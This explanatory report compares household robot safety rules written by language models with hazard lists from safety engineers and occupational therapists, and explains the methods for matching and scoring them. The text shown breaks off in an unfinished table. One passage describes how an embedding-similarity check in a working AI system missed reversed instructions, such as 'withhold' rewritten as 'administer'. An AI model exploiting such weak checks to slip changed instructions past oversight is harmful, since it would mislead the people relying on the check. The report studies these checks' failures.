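# Agreement between robot safety rules written by language models and hazard lists written by experts

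## The rules and the lists being compared

Household robots fetch, carry and clean where people live, and many newer ones take orders in ordinary language. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns each order into steps the robot can carry out. The same model can write rules in seconds about what the robot must not do, but it is harder to tell whether those rules cover the right dangers. One way to check is to compare them with a list of hazards written by experts, such as safety engineers, who analyse machines, or occupational therapists, who help people manage daily activities. The comparison shows what the rules and the list share, what the model missed and what it added.

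Suppose a robot carries a bowl of hot soup from the kitchen to the dining table while a small child plays on the floor in between. The child's grandmother, who walks with a stick, is on her way to the table. The rules and the list entries below are invented for illustration.

| Safety rules a model might write | Hazards an expert might list |
|---|---|
| Do not carry hot liquid within one metre of a child. | The child steps into the robot's path and the robot stops too late (engineer). |
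| Move slowly while holding an open container. | The robot tips while carrying a load over the edge of a mat (engineer). |
| Do not put hot food down where a child can reach it. | A loose mat lies on the grandmother's way to the table (therapist). |

The rules and hazards do not match one to one across the rows. The one-metre rule addresses both of the engineer's entries, since it keeps the soup away from the child whether the robot brakes late or tips over. Tipping on the mat calls for several rules: a speed limit, a route around the mat, and perhaps a lid on the bowl. The left column has no rule that would stop the grandmother from tripping, and the right column omits the hazard of a bowl left within the child's reach after the robot has gone.

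A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as hot soup being carried past a child. A safety rule is an instruction that limits what a robot may do, written in ordinary language or in a formal notation. A constraint is a safety rule in a form that the robot's planner (the software that chooses its steps) or its controller (the software that moves it) can check. An expert list contains the hazards that safety engineers or occupational therapists have written down for a system, a task or a home. Because rules describe actions and hazards describe conditions or events, comparing them requires a test for when a rule matches a hazard.

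ISO 12100, a machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation and from harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) builds on this distinction. In its terms, the hot soup is the hazard, the child's exposure to it is the hazardous situation, and the scald is the harm. One expert might list "hot liquid", another "child near hot liquid" and a third "scald", and a careless count would treat this single danger as three.

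Obi and colleagues also define a command as safe if none of the states that the robot passes through while carrying it out is a foreseeable hazardous situation. A complete list of these situations matters because a plan that rolls over the mat counts as safe if nobody thought of the mat.

### How a model is asked for hazards

SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues built, gives the model more structure than a simple request to list what might go wrong. The model receives the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the person being served and a statement of what the robot can do. It then works through a hazard matrix with three levels of analysis, each adding information to the one before. The answers in the last column are illustrative.

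| Level | Information in use | What the model looks for | Possible answer for the soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The command alone | Dangers of this action with this object in any setting | Soup can spill and scald |
| Deployment | The command and the scene | Dangers that the room and its occupants add or make worse | A child is playing on the route |
| User | The command, the scene and the user profile | Dangers that follow from what is known or unknown about the person | Nobody has said whether the grandmother can lift a hot bowl |

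At each level the model considers four categories of hazard, which gives twelve cells. Physical hazards include burns, blows, electric shocks and damage to objects. Psychological hazards include fear, invasion of privacy and loss of dignity. Operational hazards arise when the task exceeds what the robot can safely do, for example if its gripper cannot keep a bowl level. Consequential hazards are dangers that remain after an action has gone smoothly, such as a bowl left at the edge of the table. Obi and colleagues adapted the categories from ISO standards but did not give the model the standards.

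The model's answer is a hazard report that gives each hazard's level, category, mechanism and severity, whether the robot could prevent it, and the model's confidence. The report also lists missing information, because the prompt tells the model to flag unknown facts about the user rather than assume they are harmless.

SafeGate turns the hazards in a report into constraints by linking each one to a template from a library written by people. The templates supply three types of condition. An invariant must be true in every state, for example that the robot stays a metre from the child while it holds something hot. A guard must be true just before a particular action, for example that the table is clear before the robot puts the bowl down. An abort condition describes a danger that must never occur, and the robot halts if it does. When no template fits, SafeGate stops and prompts the user to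 create one. Because the model identifies the hazards but the constraints come largely from people, a study that scored the constraints against an expert list would partly be scoring the template writers' work.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands. It authorised 92.8 percent of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, the model SafeGate ran on, also authorised no unsafe commands when it worked from a single prompt, but it authorised only 51.8 percent of the safe ones. Structured questioning probably accounts for some of that gain, but how much is unclear because SafeGate also added the templates and a fixed decision procedure. The benchmark scores only decisions about commands, so a system could refuse the soup errand because the floor might get wet, never mention the child, and still be scored as correct.

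### How safety engineers make their lists

Hazard analysis searches for ways a system can cause harm. Risk assessment then estimates how severe and how likely that harm is, so that engineers can decide which hazards need action. An expert list may come from either stage, and one produced after risk assessment may omit hazards that the experts noticed but judged too minor to pursue.

One widely used method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through a design step by step and applies a fixed set of guide words to each step, asking how it could deviate from what the designers intended. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, used a descendant of HAZOP called SHARD on a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. They redefined its five guide words for robots, and the words carry over easily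 to the soup:

- Omission: the robot does not stop when the child approaches.
- Commission: it sets off although nobody asked for soup.
- Early: it lets go before the bowl rests on the table.
- Late: it brakes after the child has already reached it.
- Value: it misjudges the distance or grips too hard.

For each deviation, the analysts record possible causes, effects, existing protection and a recommendation for the design. Stefanakos and colleagues stress that the procedure's success depends on how creatively the analysts use the guide words. Because the procedure starts from the robot's own task, the analysts can miss a child who has no part in the delivery unless one of them thinks to include the child.

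A HAZOP can produce safety recommendations as well as a hazard list, and the recommendations are closer to safety rules. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) applies the method to MIRAS, a robot that helps patients stand up. Its hazard list includes "HN6", a fall caused by the robot putting the patient off balance, with a severity rating and references to the lines of analysis where the hazard came up. Another hazard, an incorrect position of the patient, came up in three lines. A second list contains safety recommendations, each tied to the hazards it addresses. Some of these are engineering measures that few people would think of as household rules, such as having the robot send a regular signal to the medical staff's control panel. Model-written rules are more similar to the recommendations than to the hazards, but a study comparing them with the recommendations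 would still have to exclude such measures.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control instead. As Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook*, the method assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when no component has failed. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, and *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four types:

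- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives a command that is unsafe.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- It stops the action too soon or applies it for too long.

Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, breaks an unsafe control action into its source, its type, the action and the context, with a reference to the hazard it leads to. His example is a computer that commands a shift to park while the vehicle is moving. In the soup example, the unsafe control action might read "Controller commands forward motion while the child is within stopping distance." Adding "must not" to that sentence makes it nearly a constraint, so STPA results are easier to compare with a model's rules than a bare list of dangers would be. The emphasis on timing also seems well placed, because Stefanakos and colleagues traced many of the mammography robot's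 hazards to mistimed or premature actions and to misreadings of what the system was doing, with no broken part involved.

Both methods can cover more than injury. *EHAZOP* (2024) adapts safety engineering to the ethical hazards of an assistive robot at home, including damage to human dignity. A model's rule such as "do not film the grandmother in the bathroom" could therefore match a hazard on one group of engineers' list but count as extra when compared with another's.

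Engineers can start from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (ISO 13482, 2014), which describes significant hazards and ways of dealing with them for mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. In June 2026, ISO still listed this edition as current. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was then a final draft awaiting approval.

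ISO's earlier draft of the new edition (2024) drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. An annex lists significant hazards for service robots. Several headings in the draft would apply to the soup errand, including extreme temperatures, instability while carrying loads, collisions, and autonomous decisions and actions. According to the draft, not every hazard applies to every robot, and the risk varies with how people install and use the machine. For many hazards, the robot's inherent design comes first, then safeguards, then information for the user. An engineer may therefore deal with spilled soup by specifying a covered tray, without writing any behavioural rule.

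The annex is therefore a starting point, not an expert list for a particular home. Guidance from ISO (2019) includes a worked risk assessment of a mobile servant robot, which is closer to what we need for a comparison.

### How occupational therapists make theirs

Therapists usually assess a home by visiting it with a checklist, such as HOME FAST (the Home Falls and Accidents Screening Tool) or the longer Westmead Home Safety Assessment. *Preventing Falls Among Older Adults Through Technology-Based Home Safety Assessment* (Hasegawa, Yamaga and colleagues, 2025) describes the Japanese version of the Westmead, which has 72 items arranged mostly by area of the home. Twelve cover the paths, steps and entrances outside, ten cover the floors, stairs and doorways inside, and fourteen cover the kitchen. Others cover the bedroom, bathroom, toilet and laundry, and a few single items cover topics such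 as footwear, medication and pets.

The method combines a checklist with a therapist's observation of the resident. In the case that Hasegawa and colleagues report, the resident was a woman in her early eighties with arthritic knees and Alzheimer's disease, who was falling about once a month. A therapist with 16 years of experience watched her go about her usual activities indoors and out, and marked each applicable item as a hazard or not. Excluding items for equipment she did not have or use left 52, of which the therapist marked 18 as hazards. These included dim lighting, slippers that came off easily, a bath that was hard to get into and the route from the washing machine to the drying area. A second therapist later assessed the same home by video call. How much any one list can be relied on depends partly on how far therapists agree with one another.

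The woman had scored 50 out of 56 on a standard balance test, above the range that signals a high risk of frequent falls. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that poor attention and weak awareness of risk may partly explain why she fell anyway. Neither a list of objects in the rooms nor a model given only a floor plan would have captured these factors.

Engineers list what the robot may do wrong, while therapists list what in the home may hurt a particular resident. A loose mat can appear on both lists because it can tip the robot or trip a grandmother, but many other hazards will appear on only one. The Japanese version of the Westmead checklist was made to prevent falls, so its kitchen section covers hot plates, kettles and the distance between the kitchen and the eating area, but the checklist has no item for children. A therapist who followed it closely could miss the risk of a child being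 scalded.

The remedies also differ. After the online assessment, the measures for the Japanese home included handrails, better lighting, a repositioned telephone and more suitable slippers. A rule about a robot's behaviour is no remedy for a missing handrail. Model-written rules could therefore score badly against a therapist's list for reasons that have little to do with the rules' quality, unless the comparison first excludes hazards that no robot could cause, worsen or prevent.

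### Which comparisons exist

Researchers have made several partial comparisons. Some have scored constraints that models wrote for robots against the labels of human annotators, who need not be safety engineers. Others have compared models with engineers on hazard analyses of systems that are not household robots. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), for example, described a water tank system to ChatGPT and asked whether performing a control action in a specified wrong way could lead to a specified dangerous event. People had already named the dangerous events, so the study tested whether the model could judge possible causes, not whether it could list the events itself. Other studies have compared models' assessments of home safety with those of occupational therapists, but with no robot in the home.

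Two recent robot benchmarks come close to this comparison. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) turns risks from housing and product safety standards and home-insurance surveys into 91 hazardous scenes, with 12 safe scenes as controls. Those sources reflect expert knowledge, but the benchmark tests how robot models behave during a task, and its GPT-6 Astra example shows that a model can recognise a household risk and still fail to act safely. *CAPSafe* (2026) draws its hazard categories from earlier work, brainstorming and exploration with the help of language models. Because models helped produce them, these categories are a weak check on what models leave out.

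As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored a full set of household robot rules written by a language model against a complete hazard list written by safety engineers or occupational therapists.

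## Matching rules to hazards and scoring the result

The matching criterion is the test for whether a rule matches a listed hazard. Changing the criterion can greatly change the score, even if the rules stay the same.

The table uses one entry from an engineer's list: "The robot spills hot soup on the child while driving past." For each of five criteria, it gives two hypothetical rules, one that the criterion could wrongly accept as a match for this entry and one that it could wrongly reject.

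| Matching criterion | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identical fields (object, relation, action) | "Do not carry hot soup near the child", where "near" means ten centimetres | "Do not transport hot broth close to the toddler" |
| Same cause and same harm | "Do not leave hot soup where the child can reach it" | "Stay a metre away from the child" |
| Same hazard category | "Do not leave a hot iron beside the child" | "Put a lid on the bowl", if the scorer files it under slips instead of burns |
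| Similarity of text embeddings above a threshold | "Carry hot soup past the child" | "Wait until the toddler has left the room" |
| Human or model judge with a rubric | "Be careful around children", if the rubric asks only for relevance | "Keep the bowl away from the toddler", if the judge insists on soup |

The order runs roughly from strict to loose, but a judge can be as strict as the rubric (the written scoring instructions) demands.

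### Identical fields

Matching by fields means splitting each rule and each hazard into the same few parts and requiring every part to agree. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a model that warns household robots about risky actions. They recorded hazards in a format that would suit field matching, although they used it to generate pictures rather than to score answers. A power strip under a plant becomes the triple (power strip, beneath, plant pot), and the action that makes it dangerous is "water the plant". The soup hazard might become (child, beside, route) with the action "carry hot soup".

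A rule and a hazard that agree on every field are probably about the same danger, unless the fields leave out an important distance or time limit. The more common error is to reject a good match because the labels differ. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has several language models carry out an STPA of the same system and compares the results. An early version compared identifiers, so it reported 100 percent disagreement when the models had only given the same controller different names.

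Formal notation removes the dependence on wording. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write household safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. The soup rule would look like this:

G (HoldingHotSoup → ¬ChildWithinOneMetre)

Here G means "at all times", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". To compare two formulas, the software searches for a sequence of states that satisfies the model's formula but breaks the reference formula, and then for one that does the reverse. If neither exists, the formulas are logically equivalent and count as a match, even if they are written differently.

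Equivalence is still a very strict test. A rule that keeps the robot two metres from the child would fail it, though it protects the child at least as well as the reference rule. A scorer could run the search in only one direction and accept any rule at least as strict as the reference, but then a rule that forbids holding anything would match every hazard that involves a load.

Zhan and colleagues gave models the rules in plain English and asked them only to translate them into formulas. On 91 simulated household tasks, GPT-5.5 produced an equivalent formula 71.4 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1. The models didn't have to identify any hazards, so a low score under this criterion may reflect trouble with the notation more than a gap in safety knowledge.

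### Same cause and harm, or same category

A looser criterion requires only that the rule and the hazard share a cause and a harm, even if their exact fields differ. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of safety risks for robots that run on language models, has a model write constraints in a format that suits this criterion, with a cause followed by a consequence. One example tells the robot to keep sharp objects away from children because the objects may injure them. The prompt also tells the model to leave out specific objects and situations, which makes the constraints more general and able to match more hazards.

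Most rules don't include the harm they are meant to prevent, so the scorer has to infer it. "Move slowly while holding an open container" could prevent a scald, a fall on a wet floor or a stained carpet. Matching by cause is no easier, because a chain of events has several causes. Neither late braking nor tipping on the mat appears in the one-metre rule, so a scorer who required a shared cause would not match the rule to either hazard.

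The scorer may do better to ask whether a robot that followed the rule would avoid the hazard, but would then need to know details about the robot, such as its stopping distance.

Categories are easier to apply. Choi and colleagues use seven: fire, electrical, slip or fall, cut, crush, contamination and chemical exposure. They drew these from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases and a US database of product injuries. In their test, a model sees a picture and a proposed action, decides whether the action is risky, and if so gives the category and describes the specific hazard. They score the category and description only for risky cases that the model correctly identified.

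On 329 real photographs, GPT-5.1 got the category right in 58.1 percent of those cases and the specific hazard in 33.4 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.8 and 29.3 percent. People scored much higher on a sample of 40 photographs, but they also did worse on the specific hazard (63.6 percent) than on the category (90.9 percent). A study that matched by category alone would have reported much higher agreement from the same answers.

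Matching by category can also reject a correct answer. One model identified a kettle on a wet sink but filed it under slips and falls, while the reference listed it as an electrical risk. The soup would be similarly hard to match, since none of the seven categories covers burns or scalds.

The specific hazard also seems to matter more to what a robot does next. Choi and colleagues gave warnings to models that plan a robot's actions in a simulated home and checked whether the models chose the same remedy as human annotators.

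| Content of the warning | Planner chose the annotators' remedy |
|---|---|
| Right hazard, right category | 90.4% |
| Right hazard, wrong category | 78.5% |
| Wrong hazard, right category | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

A category match on its own is therefore weak evidence that a rule would lead the robot to the right precaution.

### Similarity of text

Software can compare texts without a list of categories. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues drops common words such as "the" and treats two texts as a match if they score above 0.4. "Do not carry hot soup past the child" and "keep hot liquid away from toddlers" would then share only one of nine words, well below the threshold.

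Text embeddings can match texts that express similar ideas in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that related texts receive similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction. When Tetteh and colleagues compared the same analyses again using embeddings and a threshold of 0.5, the match rate for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints rose by 43 to 61 percentage points, entirely because of the change in matching method. They treat the embedding figure as an upper bound, and no safety engineer checked which of the extra matches were right.

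The similarity threshold for counting two hazards as a match affects the result almost as much as the matching method. Choi and colleagues used embeddings to check whether their test hazards repeated their training data. At a threshold of 0.60, about 90 percent of the test hazards in their photographs had a near match in the training set. At 0.70 the share was 55 percent, and at 0.85 it was 9 percent. They were not scoring a model's answers, but a score computed this way would also fall as the threshold rose, and there is no natural threshold to choose.

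Instructions with opposite meanings can also score as highly similar. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check that a working AI system used to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. The check flagged rewrites with a cosine similarity below 0.60, and it missed all 56 of the changed instructions Frias tested. One rewrite turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The check was weakest on changes from "must" to "should" and on altered quantities. Applied to robot safety rules, such a check could treat one metre and ten centimetres as the same distance.

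This is because a reversal often changes a single word, while a faithful paraphrase changes most of them. In Frias's texts, reversed instructions had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful paraphrases about 0.06. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise reports that embedding similarity mainly measures topic and does not capture negation.

However, embeddings can partly distinguish reversals from paraphrases. Frias also built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. The two best embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79 to 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. But the best threshold differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between pairs with many shared words and pairs with few, so no single threshold worked for both. These tests were small, with ten pairs in each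 condition and one annotator.

A hazard and the rule that correctly matches it often differ by a "not". Insensitivity to negation is useful here, because "the robot carries hot soup past the child" should match "do not carry hot soup past the child". But if a model writes a rule that permits the hazard, that rule would match just as well, so someone has to read the matched pairs and remove such rules.

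### Human and model judges

A judge reads a rule and a hazard and decides whether they describe the same danger. People can do this, but 30 rules and 20 hazards make 600 possible pairs, so many studies use a language model as the judge.

Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each hazard description with the reference. To check its verdicts, they had three computer science students judge 100 of the same cases, half of which GPT-4o had marked "correct" and half "incorrect". GPT-4o agreed closely with the students' majority vote, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The students were not safety engineers or therapists, so the result shows that the model judged as an attentive lay reader would.

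GPT-4o was often too literal when it disagreed with the students. The reference for one picture described a paper wrapper caught between the plates of a hair straightener, and the answer described a hair straightener lying on a paper document. The students recognised the same fire risk in both, but GPT-4o did not count them as a match. It also did not match a tea towel across a microwave door with a sponge inside a microwave, although the students saw an obstruction in both.

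GPT-4o could also be lenient. It accepted "there are scissors and a book on the cushion" as a match for open scissors on a sofa cushion, although much of the danger comes from the blades being open. Other work on household hazards has also found model judges too lenient.

### Precision, recall and F1

Once a study has fixed its criterion, three numbers summarise the result:

- Precision = rules that match at least one listed hazard ÷ all rules
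- Recall = listed hazards that at least one rule matches ÷ all listed hazards
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. *VSPO* (2025) uses the same formulas to compare model-written questions with reference questions, and counts a pair as a match when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.7.

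Rules and hazards do not match one to one, so precision is the share of rules that match a hazard, and recall is the share of hazards that match a rule. For example, if an expert lists 20 hazards for the soup errand and a model writes 30 rules, precision is out of 30 and recall is out of 20.

| | Loose criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that match | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Hazards covered | 14 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
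| Precision | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The two columns come from the same rules and the same hazard list, but the left one suggests that the model found most of the hazards, and the right one suggests that it missed more than half.

Some studies allow each item only one partner. Tetteh and colleagues' tool pairs the most similar items first, removes them from the pool and continues until no remaining pair is above the threshold. It then divides the number of pairs by the length of the longer list. In the soup example, the loose criterion could give at most 14 pairs, so the match rate could not exceed 14 ÷ 30, or 0.47. Several of the model's 21 matching rules must cover the same hazard as another rule, and one-to-one pairing counts the extra rules as misses.

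That may unfairly penalize a model that writes separate rules for speed, distance and a lid, since all three help with the same spill. But when several rules can match the same hazard, repetition raises precision. If the model restated one of its matching rules ten times, precision under the loose criterion would rise from 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, to 31 ÷ 40, or 0.78, although the robot would be no safer. Merging duplicate rules before scoring avoids this.

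Vague rules are harder to score. A judge with a lenient rubric might match "do not harm anyone" to all 20 hazards, which would give a list with only that rule perfect precision and recall. One safeguard is to also score the rules against an expert list for an unrelated task. If rules for carrying soup match many of the hazards of cleaning a bathroom, the matching criterion is too loose. Tetteh and colleagues ran a similar control on a different measure. Their keyword tests for hazards specific to AI tools were almost never positive on analyses of a car's automatic braking system.

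Long lists also have an advantage in recall. Tetteh and colleagues gave five models identical instructions, and the models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. A model that writes four times as many rules has four times as many chances to match a listed hazard, so a fair comparison would report the number of rules alongside recall or limit that number in advance.

None of these measures accounts for severity. Missing one of the 20 hazards lowers recall by 0.05, whether the hazard is a scalded child or a stained carpet. Precision is also ambiguous, because an unmatched rule may be pointless or may address a real hazard that the expert overlooked. Only adjudication, a later review by experts, can tell which.

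### Why kappa needs a fixed checklist

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two assessors would reach by chance. If pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Kappa works well for a checklist. In the Japanese home that Hasegawa and colleagues describe, the therapist assessed 52 items and marked 18 as hazards. If a model assessed the same 52 items and marked 20, including 13 that the therapist marked, then 5 items would be marked only by the therapist, 7 only by the model, and 27 by neither. The two would agree on 40 of the 52 items, a proportion of 0.77. Given how often each marks an item, they would agree on a proportion of about 0.54 by chance, so kappa is 0.50.

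The calculation depends on the 27 items that both left unmarked. With an open list, nobody can count the hazards that neither the expert nor the model wrote down, such as the robot spilling soup on the cat, blocking the front door or frightening a visitor. Medical recordings avoid this problem because they contain a fixed number of samples. In *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease*, pairs of experts marked bursts of brain activity called sleep spindles. The number of samples that neither expert marked is known, so the study could report both kappa and F1.

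A little algebra shows what happens when the unknown number is large. Put every distinct hazard in one pool. Let d be the number on both lists, b the number only the model named, c the number only the expert named, and a the number that neither named. The formula for kappa becomes

κ = 2(ad − bc) ÷ [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

As a grows, the terms that contain it outweigh the rest. The top approaches 2ad and the bottom approaches a(2d + b + c). The a cancels, which leaves

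κ → 2d ÷ (2d + b + c)

This is F1 for the pool. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives the same limit for c = 0.

In this form, the worked example has 14 shared hazards (those covered under the loose criterion), 6 found only on the expert list, and 9 found only in the model's rules, counting each unmatched rule as a separate hazard.

| Hazards that neither side listed | Kappa |
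|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 |
| Limit | 0.65 |

F1 for the pool is also 0.65, slightly lower than the earlier 0.70 because the 21 matching rules now count as only 14 hazards. A study that reported kappa for open lists could get almost any value in the table, depending on how many unmentioned hazards it assumed. F1 doesn't require this assumption, so it is the better choice unless the expert and the model worked through the same checklist.

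### What SAFARI shows about scoring

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large study of car safety, gives a sense of how far scores can diverge when experts' answers are the reference. Its 3,000 cases come from hazard analyses that certified engineers carried out for industrial car projects under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. None of the cases involves a household robot, but the study compares what models write with what safety engineers wrote.

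Every case concerns the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force or torque when it should not. The cases differ in road, weather, visibility, speeds and the other people on the road. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90 percent of the time, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. Wu and colleagues kept 1,000 cases for testing and ran nine models on them, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the few-shot runs, each model received three solved examples. In the chain-of-thought runs, it received the same examples and had to write out its reasoning before answering.

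In the first task, the model reads a scenario and describes the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. A judge, Qwen3.6-Max, receives the scenario, the engineers' answer and the model's answer. It scores the model's answer from 1 to 5 on each of three dimensions, using a separate rubric for each, and Wu and colleagues convert the scores to a 0-to-1 scale.

| What the judge compares with the engineers' answer | Score |
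|---|---|
| The causal chain of the hazardous event and its fit to the scenario | 0.197 |
| The physical consequences | 0.626 |
| The persons at risk | 0.971 |

No model scored above 0.200 for the causal chain in either the few-shot or the chain-of-thought runs. For persons at risk, all nine models scored between 0.956 and 0.999 in the few-shot runs, but the chain-of-thought scores varied more, from 0.680 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.000 for one of the Qwen models. GPT-5.4-mini's three scores average 0.598, which doesn't represent any of them well.

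One of the published errors is a mostly correct answer with an incomplete causal chain. The engineers described a car that unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that unexpectedly accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front. The two would match if they only needed the same cause and the same harm. Wu and colleagues count the answer as an error because it leaves out the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can avoid the crash. The scenario summary printed with the example gives the distance but not the slope, so it is unclear whether the model could have known about the hill.

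The criterion accounts for only part of the gap between 0.2 and 0.97, because naming the persons at risk is also easier than explaining how the malfunction leads to the crash. The scenario already specifies which other road users are present and whether the car has a driver, so naming the persons at risk takes little more than copying. In the soup errand, the equivalent would be giving a model credit for noticing that a child is in the room, and then asking how the child might get hurt.

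Wu and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of certified engineers on 180 outputs. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, with Spearman coefficients (which compare rankings) ranging from 0.81, for the causal chain, to 0.95. They also used GPT-5.5 as a second judge for outputs from two Qwen models, in case Qwen3.6-Max was biased towards models from its own family, and the correlations with the engineers hardly changed.

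These checks support the judge's ranking of answers more than its absolute scores. If the judge gave every answer one point less than the engineers, the correlation would still be perfect. A score of 0.2 for the causal chain corresponds to about 1.8 out of 5 if the conversion is linear, and the engineers might have given a higher or lower average. Wu and colleagues write that models generally perform well at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with the scores for the causal chain.

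In the second task, the model rates how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well people could control it. A fixed table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level. The levels run from QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, through A to D, the most demanding. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with a macro-F1 of 0.261. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the separate levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. A program with a few hand-written rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

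A different model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, ranks first on plain accuracy. It matched the engineers' level in 53.3 percent of cases with chain-of-thought prompting, up from 23.7 percent with few-shot prompting, but its macro-F1 rose only from 0.178 to 0.247. The cases lean heavily towards QM, and across the nine models chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of A, B and C cases wrongly placed in QM from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from choosing this common, lenient answer more often. A household study could have the same problem if most of the hazards on its list were minor, because a model that labelled everything minor would look accurate.

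The part of SAFARI closest to a robot's safety rules is the safety goal, a sentence stating what the car must ensure. The same judge compared each model's goal with the engineers' goal, and the scores ran from 0.223 to 0.557. Even on this task, the models had a large advantage over a model writing rules for a home robot, because the scenario they were given already included what would go wrong with the car.

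## Robot constraints scored against human annotators

Some studies resemble the soup errand more closely than SAFARI does. In these studies, a model receives a household scene and a task and identifies what the robot must avoid. Its answers are compared with labels that people wrote or checked. None of the studies appears to use labels from safety engineers or occupational therapists.

### One question for each object and relation

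Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a safety filter for a robot arm, which is software that checks each movement command and alters it if it would break a constraint. A language model writes some of the constraints after receiving a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the names of the objects around it. They come in three types:

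- A spatial constraint names a place where the held object must not go, such as above a laptop. The filter recognises 12 relations, including above, under and around.
- A behavioural constraint tells the robot to be cautious near a particular object, which makes it approach more slowly.
- A pose constraint tells the robot not to rotate what it is holding.

For a cup of water near a laptop, the full set of constraints is (laptop, above), (laptop, caution) and constrained rotation, which means the arm must not carry the cup over the laptop, must slow down near it and must limit how far the cup turns. Brunke and colleagues (*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, 2025) contrast this with a dry sponge, which the arm may turn freely and carry over the laptop at normal speed.

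In the soup example, a model could write (child, above), (child, caution) and constrained rotation, which would deal with most ways of spilling soup on the child. But it could not write a constraint that makes the robot wait until the child has left the room. The format also cannot express the hazard of the loose mat on the grandmother's way to the table, because every constraint concerns the object in the gripper.

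To test GPT-4o, Brunke and colleagues compiled more than 50 correct constraints of all three types. They prompted the model in two ways, either asking for every constraint in a scene at once or asking about a single object and relation at a time, with separate questions about caution and rotation.

| Prompting method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 29% | 78% |
| One prompt per pair | 60% | 99% |

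For every 100 constraints in the reference, the single prompt would produce 78 correct ones and about 190 extras. The separate prompts would produce 99 correct ones and about 66 extras.

Asking about each pair of object and relation replaces an open question with a checklist. With ten objects around the robot, the model answers 120 questions about spatial relations, ten about caution and one about rotation. It doesn't have to identify the space above the laptop as a possible danger unprompted, only confirm it when asked, which probably explains much of the gain in recall. Someone still had to choose the 12 relations, and the questions don't cover dangers that fit none of them.

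Two in five of the constraints from the better method were not in the reference. These extra constraints also matter, because each one restricts the robot. Some may be sensible precautions that the labellers overlooked, but Brunke and colleagues do not report whether anyone checked.

Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on the validation part of the data. If the published scores come from the same part, scores on new constraints would probably be lower. The set is also so small that one constraint can change recall by almost two percentage points. They describe the constraints as common sense and do not explain who labelled them.

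They also ran the filter on a real arm, with a person steering by keyboard. Without any filter, the arm spent an average of 11 to 70 percent of its time breaking at least one constraint, depending on the scene and the object it held. With the filter, it never broke one. This result covers only the constraints that the system had generated, so if GPT-4o had left out the laptop, carrying water over it would not have counted as a violation.

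### Constraints for feeding, cooking, grooming and bathing

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the soup errand because its robot works beside a person who needs care. Its system, E²-CARE, writes each constraint as a tuple, a fixed sequence of five parts. The right-hand column shows how the one-metre soup rule would fit this format.

| Part of the tuple | What it specifies | Soup rule |
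|---|---|---|
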